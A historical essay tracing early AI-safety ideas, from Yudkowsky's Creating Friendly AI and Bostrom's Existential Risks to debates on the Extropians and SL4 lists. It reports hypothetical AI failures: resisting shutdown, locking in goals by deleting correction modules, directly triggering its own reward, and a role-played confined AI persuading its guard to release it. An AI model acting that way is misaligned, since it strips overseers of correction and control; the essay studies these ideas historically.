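In September 2000 Yudkowsky decided to write a web page on Friendly AI, which took him eight months. On 18 April 2001 Yudkowsky (2001), in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, asked the Extropians to comment on it. The page was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the length of the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, the plan it belonged to. *Wired* covered it the next day in *Making HAL Your Pal*, where McCullagh (2001) introduced Yudkowsky as a 21-year-old who had devoted his young life to planning for computers far smarter than people.

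Bostrom, who was then at Yale, had a long draft of his own, which he presented in April at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. On 12 May, Bostrom (2001) told the Extropians in *Existential Risks* that a "presentable version" was online, and warned anyone going to the transhumanist conference in Berlin that he would give the paper again there. The WTA's journal, newly renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, published it in March 2002. Bostrom's website now has "Oxford University" under the title, but according to Oxford's own record of the article, he was at Yale when it appeared.

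### How to build an AI that stays friendly

The version Yudkowsky formally released on 15 June had grown to 909 kilobytes. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) required a Friendly AI to help people and not harm them once it could make real-world plans, however intelligent it became. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that works only while the AI is limited or believes something false. He also assumed that nobody could restrain it by force and that it might improve very quickly. Ben Goertzel, who expected slower progress within an ordinary human economy, had already discussed this with him on SL4. In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he hoped to change Goertzel's mind, or at least persuade him that it made sense to "overdesign" for the fast case.

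He was confident that this was possible partly because he thought human beings had their bad motives from evolution, which had favoured traits such as seeking power. People expect an AI to seize power or resent its makers because human beings do, but he argued that an AI would lack these traits unless someone put them in or bred the AI by a process like natural selection, which he thought unsafe. He believed that fears of rebellion, and the laws and restraints people proposed in response, rested on a mistake about what kind of mind an AI would be.

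He then gave the AI a single goal to value for its own sake, which he called a supergoal. Everything else was a subgoal, which the AI pursued only as a means to the supergoal. In this design the AI tries to improve itself because it predicts that a better version will do more good. It has no reason to make itself unfriendly, since that would defeat the purpose of the improvement. Bostrom had made much the same argument to Yudkowsky in 1999, and Yudkowsky had disputed it.

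Programmers might still describe the supergoal badly, so Yudkowsky proposed that the AI treat what they tell it about Friendliness as sensory data, to be weighed like any other evidence. It would then learn from their corrections instead of seeing them as interference. He imagined a planet where two political parties both want fewer accidents but disagree about which side of the road is safer to drive on. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and would not need to join either party.

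He also wanted the AI to learn how people choose between moral beliefs, for instance by preferring consistent and unbiased ones, so that it could correct an error that all its programmers shared. If a later researcher wrote a better document called *Creating Friendlier AI*, a perfect Friendly AI could redesign itself to follow it. The AI should also be able to examine how its design came about and distinguish what its makers intended from what got in by accident.

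Yudkowsky used this to answer a stock objection in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone. The story is alarming, he wrote, because everybody who hears it already knows that this behaviour is unfriendly. An AI that fully understood the judgement behind that verdict would reach it too. Bostrom had made a similar reply in 1998, but he had no method for making a machine care what people meant. By 2001 Yudkowsky had at least a design intended to do that.

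In case the design failed, he added what he called a controlled ascent. A program would count the AI's improvements to itself and compare them with how closely the programmers had been watching. For an AI of middling ability, he suggested three thresholds. After 50,000 unwatched improvements, the AI would want to stop and would call the programmers. At 51,000, it would want to save its state and shut down. At 51,050, ordinary code would shut it down regardless. His reason for the rule was that improving too far without guidance might make the AI unfriendly later. He thought the AI would have to accept this reason, because a sufficiently able AI would notice a shutdown it disagreed with and might resist it.

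Nobody had a self-improving AI to test any of this on. Yudkowsky argued that no law could guarantee a Friendly AI, because a court could not check, for example, whether the programmers had deceived themselves about their motives when they instructed the AI. This argument also points to a weakness in his own approach, since the programmers would have the same trouble checking themselves.

Drexler and Goertzel both praised the document, and Yudkowsky printed their praise at the front. Others objected to what a successful Friendly AI might do. Yudkowsky guessed that it would become a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would let people do nearly anything except harm each other, and would offer each of them a six-billionth share of the system's resources. In June 2002 a subscriber told him that absolute enforcement of this kind is "intrinsically evil", whoever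 does the enforcing. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether the laws of physics were evil. He also complained that people kept confusing the Sysop, which was speculation, with the principles of Friendly AI. In the document he had insisted that the AI's values and the facts, not the programmers, should determine whether there would be a Sysop.

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the Singularity Institute had failed to recognise how important the political process is in making AI safe. Yudkowsky quoted the objection in his reply.

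### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Yudkowsky's document was about a single danger and how to engineer it away. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed that danger among many others. He first sorted risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and by whether the victims can recover. Car theft is a personal risk that the owner can recover from, while genocide is a local risk that its victims can't. Damage to the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can recover from it. An existential risk affects everyone, and humanity can't recover from it. Bostrom defined it as one in which a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

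The second half of the definition is what made the idea new. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie had published a book on human extinction in 1996, and Bostrom drew on it repeatedly. But Bostrom also counted futures in which people survive and lose everything they might have become. With a nod to T. S. Eliot, he divided existential disasters into four kinds:

- bangs, in which intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly, through accident or malice;
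- crunches, in which people live on but can never develop into posthumans, the greatly enhanced beings transhumanists hoped to become;
- shrieks, in which some form of posthumanity arrives, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable;
- whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

He listed eleven possible bangs, roughly in order of probability, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off, and just ahead of an engineered virus. In his example, the builders mistakenly turn a subgoal into a supergoal. They ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing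 the person who asked.

Bostrom also listed a faulty superintelligence among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the wrong goals without necessarily killing everyone. In another shriek, a small group controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on the future. In a note to the crunches, he considered a machine that decides to hold humanity back for ever, and concluded that this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a kind of posthumanity itself. He thought a conventional war between people and robots of about human ability, familiar from films, was extremely unlikely.

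Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and he thought the best estimate might be considerably higher. This was his "subjective opinion", and he did not derive it from the separate risks. He wrote that scholars had published more about the dung fly than about existential risk, and that even a probability of about 1 per cent would justify serious attention.

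*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's definition of existential risk sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that disasters causing enormous suffering fall outside it if humanity survives them. Bostrom had written that calling a disaster endurable doesn't make it acceptable or minor. But he also called the world wars "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, which the critics can fairly cite.

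Under this definition, humanity also can't avoid existential risk by giving up technology. Staying at its present level forever would mean losing its potential, which is itself an existential disaster, the type Bostrom called a crunch. Someone who doesn't share the transhumanist hope of becoming posthuman has little reason to call this an existential disaster. Bostrom noted in passing that a long delay might also be a disaster if what matters is that people now alive become posthuman, but he did not try to settle the question.

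### What to speed up and what to slow down

Bostrom didn't think governments could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential. A leaky ban is good enough for many technologies, but a single breach might be fatal if the technology is a self-copying machine that could destroy the biosphere. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he proposed "differential technological development", which meant slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangerous ones. Vaccines should come before new biological weapons, for example, and defences against destructive nanomachines before the machines themselves.

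He put superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He argued, as he did again in 2003, that people would have to face its dangers anyway, and that if it came early it could help with other dangers. It could advise on policy, and by speeding up work on nanotechnology it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and an adequate defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make uploading much easier, which would matter if copied human minds were a safer route to superintelligence than AI.

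This argument has a gap, because a danger that people must face sooner or later may not be equally large whenever they face it. If a few more years of work would make a superintelligence much safer, the case for having it early is weaker, and Bostrom did not weigh that gain in safety against the benefits of an early arrival. Yudkowsky was arguing about this trade-off with a subscriber on the Extropians list.

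### "Keeping AI at bay"

Eugene Leitl, who wrote from Munich, had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI for months. In January 2001 he wrote that any AI useful enough to be worth building would be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky replied that an uncontrollable AI need not be unfriendly, since Gandhi and Martin Luther King were neither docile nor controllable. In late April, in a thread called "Keeping AI at bay", Leitl wrote that he didn't care what AIs wanted. He argued that if they were big, fast, growing exponentially and subject to evolutionary pressure, any non-negligible chance of catastrophe made it "a monumentally bad idea" to attempt them.

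Leitl agreed with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In *Wired* a year earlier, Joy had called for humanity to give up certain lines of research, including AI and nanotechnology, a policy known as relinquishment. Leitl cared less about the name than about waiting: "just hold the horses until we're ready".

In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied on 30 April that nobody can eliminate existential risk, so the aim must be to minimise the total. He accused people who cannot tolerate any such risk of making an arithmetic mistake by preferring a 1 per cent chance of no risk, with a 99 per cent chance of a 60 per cent risk, to the certainty of a 20 per cent risk. The first option represents trying to stop AI, which nearly always fails and leaves rogue groups developing it in secret. The second represents developing it openly.

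The ban has a total risk of 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.60, or 59.4 per cent, which is almost three times the 20 per cent risk of going ahead. Someone who treats a 60 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk as equally disastrous sees a 99 per cent chance of disaster with the ban and a 100 per cent chance without it, and so chooses the ban.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the figures, which Yudkowsky invented as an illustration. The June version of his document compares a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk with a certain 20 per cent risk, raising the overall risk of the cautious option to 85.5 per cent. With the April figures, a ban would be the safer choice only if it had a better than two-in-three chance of removing the risk altogether. If a failed ban left a risk of about 20 per cent instead of 60, the two options would be almost equally risky. The comparison therefore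 depends almost entirely on how much more dangerous AI becomes when an attempt to stop it fails.

Leitl had also asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban, and a delay could be worthwhile even if somebody eventually builds AI. Yudkowsky had explained in detail why slowing down would increase risk, and he told Leitl to explain in as much detail why it would reduce risk. He also linked to the policy chapter of his own document, where he argued that computers would keep getting faster whatever happened to AI research. With more computing power, building an AI would take less cleverness, until any good programmer could do it, or even do it by accident. But making an AI friendly takes understanding, which faster hardware doesn't provide. He thought that in 2001 only someone brilliant could have built an AI, and such a person might also make it friendly. Each year of delay would make it possible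 for less able people to build one, and a ban would put those who ignored it ahead.

This is a serious argument against stopping all work on AI while hardware improves. It is weaker against Leitl, who wanted to use the time to prepare. Yudkowsky expected to improve his own theory "with time and experience", which suggests that some waiting would help, as long as work on Friendliness continued. He would probably have replied that fringe groups would catch up, but he had no estimate of how quickly.

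Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought that a ban would fail and that the order in which technologies arrive matters. They wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, for the same reason. Bostrom also proposed "Maxipok", a rule for choosing between risky policies by maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Applied to Yudkowsky's April figures, the rule favours going ahead, which gives an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 40.6 per cent otherwise.

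Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about the role of governments. Yudkowsky opposed regulation as well as relinquishment, because he expected Congress to settle on something like Asimov's laws. He thought the best way to change the order in which technologies arrive was almost always to pick the one you like and accelerate it, as the Singularity Institute was doing with Friendly AI. Bostrom wanted to slow down dangerous technologies as well as speed up good ones, and he accepted regulation and close monitoring of nanotechnology. If a country refused to cooperate and persuasion failed, he thought others might have to use force against it, even pre-emptively.

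### Who coined "existential risk"?

Yudkowsky used the phrase "existential risk" in his message to Leitl twelve days before Bostrom announced his paper, but he credited the term to Bostrom. After mentioning planetary risks, he added in brackets, "what Nick Bostrom calls 'existential' risks - is that paper out yet, Nick?" He may have learned of the term and the paper from Bostrom's talk in Palo Alto that month.

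Bostrom also claimed the term as his own. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, an undated notice for the Foresight Institute's website, he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'", and Bostrom (2009) described the 2002 article as the paper that introduced the concept. Somebody else may have put the two words together earlier, since "existential" is a fairly common adjective. But by the end of April 2001 at least one other regular on the list regarded the term as Bostrom's.

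### Who had read whom

Each man used the other's draft within weeks. Bostrom cited version 0.9 of Friendly AI, which suggests that he read it between 18 April, when that version came out, and 15 June, when version 1.0 replaced it. He referred readers to it for more on badly programmed superintelligence, and his own account of that failure, in which a subgoal becomes a supergoal, uses the terms of Yudkowsky's design. He cited it again in the appendix on friendly superintelligence, which might serve as a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level able to stop competition from eroding everything people value. Yudkowsky had given the Sysop a similar role.

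In the June version Yudkowsky quoted Bostrom's definitions of existential risk and of a bang, and pointed out that badly programmed superintelligence was "number four out of eleven" on Bostrom's list. He must have added this after 12 May, if on 30 April he was still asking whether the paper was out. The surviving edition is a later reissue that gives the article's 2002 date, but it links to the web address that Bostrom had announced on the mailing list.

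It is harder to say who influenced whom on the order of technologies. Yudkowsky had been arguing against delay since 1998. The version he put out on 18 April had a section comparing Friendly AI with other technologies, and he repeated the point about nanotechnology to Leitl. Bostrom made his paper public later and did not cite Yudkowsky on this point. He may have reached the same conclusion independently, or taken it from discussions that both men had followed for years.

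Bostrom thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments, but not Yudkowsky. He also thanked Leslie, as well as Hanson, who appears eight times in the references, twice as a joint author, on subjects from uploading to extraterrestrial life. He thanked the philosopher Peter Singer and Bill Joy, whose proposal Yudkowsky had spent that spring attacking, for discussions.

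## The SL4 list: a narrower forum around Yudkowsky

By the time Yudkowsky argued with Leitl on the Extropians list in April 2001, he had been running a smaller list of his own for more than a year. He called it SL4, short for "shock level 4". The name came from a scale he published in 1999 to measure how much technological change a person can contemplate calmly:

- Level 0 is the technology of everyday life, and most people stop there.
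- Level 1 is the frontier of present technology, such as virtual reality or living to a hundred.
- Level 2 includes medical immortality and travel between planets, and suits the average science-fiction fan.
- Level 3 includes nanotechnology, uploading and AI of human ability. Yudkowsky placed extropians and transhumanists here.
- Level 4 is the singularity, with minds far beyond the human and the end of life as we know it. He thought hardly anyone but Singularitarians was comfortable with it.

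According to the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, you have probably picked your level correctly if lower ones seem boring and higher ones "look flaky". Yudkowsky thought you could usefully explain ideas one level above a person's own, but anything higher would only frighten them. The Extropians' usual subjects, such as cryonics, space colonies and nanotechnology, belong to levels 2 and 3. A list for level 4 could take these for granted and start with what a superintelligence would do.

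### When the list began

Subscribers had tried to move this subject off the Extropians list before. During the debate on Vinge in September 1998, one created a list on the nature of superintelligence and how people might achieve it. Another message in the thread, *Singularity mailing list*, recommended a second list, on practical ways to survive the singularity.

Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list of April 1999 was more ambitious. In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) complained that the Extropians list had too little talk about what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. He wanted to attract "Internet tycoons", science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and he approved each member himself. Since Singularitarians had more brains than money, he expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire". Except for brief mentions,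 he barred philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future is desirable in principle, and sent people who wanted to discuss them back to the Extropians. These rules would have barred the argument he had been having with Bostrom a month earlier about whether an AI's values would last.

The sources disagree about when SL4 began. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, a wiki page by members of the later online community, dates it to "around 2001". Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first email to 6 February 2000, which fits the surviving messages much better. On 12 March 2000 a subscriber sent the list a *Washington Post* report on Bill Joy's warning about human extinction, and the text survives in a reply of 2 April. The archive's numbering can be misleading. Message number one, turbocrazed's *New Chip Mimics Human Brain* (2000), which passed on a news story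 about a brain-like chip, dates from 22 June, while the earlier messages have numbers above 21,000.

SL4 began just after the 1990s, about five months before the Singularity Institute was incorporated in July 2000 and more than a year before *Creating Friendly AI* appeared.

Early posts to the list did not always deal with the Shock Level 4 ideas it was named for. In the reply of 2 April, the chief executive of a software company proposed that humanity meet Joy's challenge with his firm's technology, and offered a telephone answering service as a working example of "social automation".

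### Rules, size and members

SL4 was easier to join than the Singularitarian list, and it allowed ethics and philosophy. In February 2002, *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the list's first live chat, which took place on the Extropy Institute's server. It described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" list. Moderators kept it to advanced topics and discouraged people from repeating the basics.

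Judging by the archive's numbering, SL4 carried about six messages a day between 12 December 2002 (message 5,877) and 1 October 2004 (message 9,898). The Extropians list averaged about seven times as many.

The list had close ties to the Singularity Institute from the start. Yudkowsky signed his posts as the Institute's research fellow, and its co-founder, Brian Atkins, also used the list. In October 2000 Atkins forwarded a message that Goertzel had posted on SL4 to a critic on the Extropians list. He told the critic that the Institute should be the least of his worries, since it had no plans to breed AIs by evolutionary methods.

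Yudkowsky stayed on the Extropians list when he founded SL4. In November 2000, when More tightened the approval procedure for newcomers, Yudkowsky protested that barriers to entry would kill the list. He said the first reason he was still there was that it was the "de facto major rendezvous point for futurists". He wanted moderators who used their powers, and a check on each newcomer's first five messages instead of a request for a physical address. At that point he evidently saw the Extropians list as the place to meet people and SL4 as the place to work on one problem.

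Subscribers discussed Friendly AI, the speed of takeoff, consciousness and what would happen to an uploaded person's personality. In 2002 they also followed Yudkowsky's role-played conversations testing whether a confined AI could persuade someone to release it. Bostrom cited the experiment the next year.

### Goertzel's doubts

Ben Goertzel was the most prominent person on SL4 building his own AI, and he liked Yudkowsky's work but did not accept all of it. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, notes from January 2001, he doubted that friendliness would last. He pictured many generations of AIs, each designing or breeding the next, that might settle into being either friendly or indifferent to humans. If many more paths led to indifference, random changes would eventually make most of the population indifferent, however friendly the first generation was. He quotes a reply, probably Yudkowsky's,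 that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help must be friendly enough to want friendly offspring. Goertzel thought they probably would be, but he doubted that this would still be true of "the 99'th generation after that".

This is a stronger objection than the usual one about rebelling robots, because it doesn't depend on the programmers failing. Yudkowsky's answer works if each generation copies its goals almost perfectly and can check the result. Goertzel is right if a little is lost each time, but neither of them could say how much would be lost.

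In March 2002 Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to describe the goals of Novamente, the system Goertzel was then designing. Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, said he had found the goals too hard to explain separately from the rest of the system, and instead posted an unpolished draft on Friendly AI from his book. That June they disagreed about Kurzweil. Goertzel credited Kurzweil with helping people understand the singularity, and thought Kurzweil wanted to steer it in a better direction. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, replied that Kurzweil only wanted to predict it, and that whenever the two of them had spoken, Kurzweil had met the idea of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". By then Yudkowsky cared less about whether people believed in the singularity than about whether they were trying to change how it turned out.

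### Hibbard on happiness

Hibbard's dispute with the Singularity Institute lasted longer. In December 2002 he proposed on SL4 that people build superintelligent machines that learn by reinforcement, with human happiness as the reward and unhappiness as the punishment.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: FAI and SSSM*, argued that a machine whose programmers had given it modules that change its goals in response to events would stop learning values as soon as it could rewrite itself. The machine would judge the modules by its current goals and see that replacing those goals would make them less likely to be achieved. It would therefore delete the modules, and its goals would stay as they were at that point. Bostrom had told him in 1999 that a mind does not want to change its fundamental values, and Yudkowsky had disputed the claim for weeks. Here he treated it as a danger, because a mind that keeps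 its values will also keep its programmers' mistakes.

Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky was assuming a crude kind of reinforcement learning, in which the machine has no model of the world to help it work out which earlier action led to a later reward. Yudkowsky said that he had assumed such a model and that it made no difference. His argument does depend on another assumption, that the machine pursues its current goals and not the reward itself. But Hibbard's design has a problem even without that assumption, because a machine that pursued the reward would keep the modules and could then switch the reward on directly, the shortcut Bostrom described in 1997.

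Yudkowsky also asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from its programmers' philosophical errors.

### Hibbard on politics

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard criticised the Institute's own plans in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He complained that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He also objected that they defined friendliness in a way that only a superintelligence could work out, and so did not specify the values that would guide the machine until it reached that level. His main objection was political. Individual researchers might have the breakthrough ideas, he wrote, but the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, not $5,000, and the organisations that owned them would choose profit or military power as their values. He argued that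 only a strong public movement, with a government agency to enforce the rules, could make them protect everybody.

Yudkowsky replied point by point. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and the problem is people doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who tries to build a superintelligence for profit doesn't understand the subject well enough to get what they asked for, so a struggle over an AI's values is only "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought regulators could not help, because even he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them. He admitted that his theory was incomplete and was alarmed that he did not have the full specification.

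He also listed six assumptions he found in Hibbard's proposal and rejected all of them. These included the ideas that AI is a tool like any other, that everyone's AI improves at about the same rate, and that officials could tell from a design whether it is safe. If AI were like that, he said, he might "write it off as ordinary politics".

Yudkowsky's argument was weakest on the people who would build AI. He found it hard to believe that anyone able to master Friendly AI would use it for something "so small and mean". He no longer thought great intelligence made a machine good, but he still thought the right kind of understanding would make its builders good, or at least cooperative. Hibbard drew the opposite lesson from history. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the few who understood the problem, Hibbard could object that they would depend on whoever paid them.

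Two weeks into the argument, Goertzel suggested that the disagreement depended on timing. If one program might suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control, the Institute's concerns were the relevant ones. If true AI came gradually, there would be time for regulation and peer review. His own guess was a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find reassuring. Hibbard accepted this on 26 May. He expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and the singularity to follow years or decades later, because machines would need long experience to learn good judgement. To the objection that regulation would hold back only honest developers, he answered that outlaw projects would have to hide their computers and staff, while a public effort could have a budget as large as the Manhattan Project's or larger. He put the probability that unregulated AI would be unsafe at close to 1.

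Hibbard wrote that most members of SL4 wanted AI without regulation. He was on the losing side of that argument and had not counted members' views, so he may have been wrong about the majority, but Yudkowsky clearly opposed regulation. Hibbard also accused the Institute of contempt for democracy and compared it to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. Even so, the Institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation, and he wrote one.

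### Smiley faces

The two men met again in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated drafts of two book chapters. In one he criticised Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple machine to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and gestures, and then hard-wire the result as the values of a more intelligent machine. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

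Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by a smiley. Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easy, and that the problem is how the machine groups them. Suppose its training set has three human smiles marked as good, and some dogs, cats, boats and cars marked as bad. Later it meets new human smiles and molecular smileys. It can tell them apart, but nothing in the new examples determines whether a smiley belongs with the smiles. That depends on the rule the machine formed during training, which may not be the rule its teachers had in mind. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects how it classifies them, and by the time it can make them, it no longer needs to accept correction.

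By 2004 Hibbard had replaced hard-wiring with continuous learning, in which people's agreement keeps correcting the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky thought this shifted the problem to what counts as "agreement", and imagined a machine satisfied by tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard could fairly object that one absurd example does not prove that every such system must fail. But he was relying on the machine's intelligence to work out what its teachers meant, as Bostrom had in 1998 when he assumed a superintelligence would know how to apply the word "human".

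In the same exchange Yudkowsky disowned *Creating Friendly AI*. He called it "a legitimate example of what not to do", and later said he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct.

### Bostrom's essay and the distance from Oxford

Bostrom also used SL4. In autumn 2004 he told its members that he had finished *The Future of Human Evolution*, an essay that had been half-written since 2001. It argues that evolution might lead somewhere dreadful while seeming to progress, because competition could favour agents who only work over those who enjoy art, friendship or jokes. His announcement survives in Michael Wilson's reply of 1 October. Wilson hoped to hear Bostrom speak at a British transhumanist meeting the following weekend, and he wrote of "Bostrom's singleton (Sysop)" as if Bostrom's idea and Yudkowsky's Sysop were the same.

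One of the seven, Sebastian Hagen, said that becoming an all-work mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. He cared only about whatever had objective moral relevance, did not know what that was, and wanted more intelligence applied to finding out. This was close to the position Yudkowsky had defended against Bostrom in December 1998, but SL4 had since come round to Bostrom's side on the central question of that debate. Wilson told Hagen that rational agents would probably consider such a person "a time bomb", and that nobody respected the idea of creating a singularity just to see what happened anymore.

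Neither Sandberg nor Hanson appears in Wilson's reply or in the exchanges with Goertzel and Hibbard. These are only a few threads out of thousands of messages, so either man may have posted elsewhere on the list. But Hanson and Sandberg had been among the main critics of a sudden takeoff in 1998, and on SL4 Goertzel and Hibbard took that role.

A separate circle was therefore forming, with its own vocabulary and an institute at its centre. It was not yet based in the Bay Area. Hibbard was in Wisconsin and Wilson apparently in Britain. Yudkowsky's clock was four hours behind Greenwich in May 2003, matching summer time on the American east coast, and seven hours behind by June 2006, matching California. The circle was not closed, since Yudkowsky and Hibbard copied their 2006 quarrel to the WTA and Extropy lists.

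### From the list to the blogs

According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with people on SL4 who could not reason as he thought they should. After failing to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, he mostly stopped posting there to work on AI safety. He then decided he had to teach rationality first. He still posted long messages to SL4 in June 2006, but by the end of that year he had a better place to teach.

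Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006. The *Timeline of the rationality community* reproduces an early list of its 21 contributors. Six of them, Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, Finney and McCluskey, had written on the Extropians list in the 1990s. When Yudkowsky moved his teaching to the blog, he rejoined people who had been largely absent from SL4. In 2009 he started LessWrong with his posts from Overcoming Bias.

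Other regulars made the same move. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists Dai's posts on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009. Goertzel moved his objections to his own blog. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, he wrote that he had still not seen a clear logical argument for the Institute's view of the danger.

In March 2011 a subscriber suggested formally closing SL4 and preserving its archive. He estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. Few people responded, and he unsubscribed, saying that only spam had arrived since his last email.

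## What the two institutes took from the lists and what they took from elsewhere

When the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, the Singularity Institute was five years old and had just moved to California. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, their respective leading thinkers, had argued with each other on the Extropians list in the 1990s, but they found their staff, money and research topics in different places.

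### Who came through the lists

The Singularity Institute grew directly out of the Extropians list, where Yudkowsky met Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. In July 2000 they founded the Institute with Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its declared purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

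The founders kept using the lists to find help. In July 2002, Yudkowsky wanted someone to guard a role-played AI and refuse to release it. David McFadzean, who had managed the Extropians list in 1996, volunteered and ended up letting the AI out. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on rationality. The Institute announced Tyler Emerson as director in March 2004. It also sponsored the WTA's annual conferences in 2004 and 2005.

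Bostrom had to hire through a university. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that he was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy by 2003. One of his earliest recruits was Sandberg, who had taken a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Stockholm and then worked on an exhibition explaining the brain to everyone "from kindergarten kids to professors". At his interview in July 2005, Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the faculty staff assessing him and persuaded them that he was good at web design. He got the job and started in January 2006.

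Bostrom already knew about Sandberg's web design, since Sandberg had made the picture for the WTA's first website in 1998. Their years of working together on the WTA probably explain why Bostrom wanted him, although Ough does not say so. That work would not have impressed a panel of Oxford philosophers, and his doctorate probably mattered more to them. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history he wrote when the institute closed, Sandberg (2024) recalls that some candidates had to show work that outside faculty members on the appointment panel could understand. He admits that the history is neither unbiased nor complete.

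When Sandberg arrived, he rented what he called a "silly little room in Derek's house". The owner was Derek Parfit, one of the most influential moral philosophers of the time, who had no part in the lists. Bostrom had the master bedroom and collected the rent from the other lodgers, while Parfit slept in a tiny room and kept odd hours at All Souls College.

Neither did several others who shaped the institute. Julian Savulescu directed the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which shared offices with Bostrom's group for years. He and Bostrom edited *Human Enhancement* (2009), a collection of essays by moral philosophers. Toby Ord, whom Ough names among Bostrom's first selections, had moved from computer science to philosophy. Peter Singer's argument about what we owe to people dying far away had persuaded him to give away most of his earnings.

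Ord and Bostrom published *The Reversal Test* in the journal *Ethics* in 2006. The paper offers a way to check whether people who oppose raising human intelligence are merely attached to things as they are. If they think that more intelligence would be bad and that less would also be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. The paper defended a transhumanist conclusion in a leading philosophy journal, which is what Bostrom had hoped for when he founded the WTA, and he wrote it with a co-author who had not come from the movement.

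Ough calls Drexler an Extropian and an "early hire", but Sandberg, who was working at the Oxford institute, dates Drexler's arrival to 2011, six years after the institute was founded and twenty-five years after Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. Hanson had a looser position as a research associate. Sandberg and Hanson are the clearest cases, apart from Bostrom, of people who took part in the Extropians' arguments and then held positions at the institute.

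### Thiel's money and Martin's

Little is known about the Singularity Institute's earliest finances. It began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, after it received tax-exempt status. *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopaedia entry that a blog reposted that year, describes an organisation that at first worked mainly over the internet, so it did not need to be in any particular place. It was based in the Atlanta area until 2 February 2005, when it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area. This is consistent with the time zone on Yudkowsky's emails, which changed from Eastern to Californian time.

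In 1999 Yudkowsky had hoped for a "random millionaire", and six years later Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, offered to match donations to the Institute up to $100,000 between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006. Other donors gave enough to claim the full match, so the campaign raised $200,000. Thiel joined the Institute's board of advisers on 13 February, and in May the Institute held its first Singularity Summit, a public conference, at Stanford University.

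According to Timelines, Thiel and later his foundation were important funders of the Institute from this campaign until 2015. Timelines also lists the date of Thiel's big donation as an open question, so the $100,000 is not a reliable measure of his support. The Institute moved to California ten months before the matching campaign, so that money did not pay for the move, though the move may have made it easier to meet people like Thiel.

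Thiel later turned against Yudkowsky, whom he had funded. In September 2025 he told a private audience that this century's Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to recordings quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. He was referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and to Yudkowsky.

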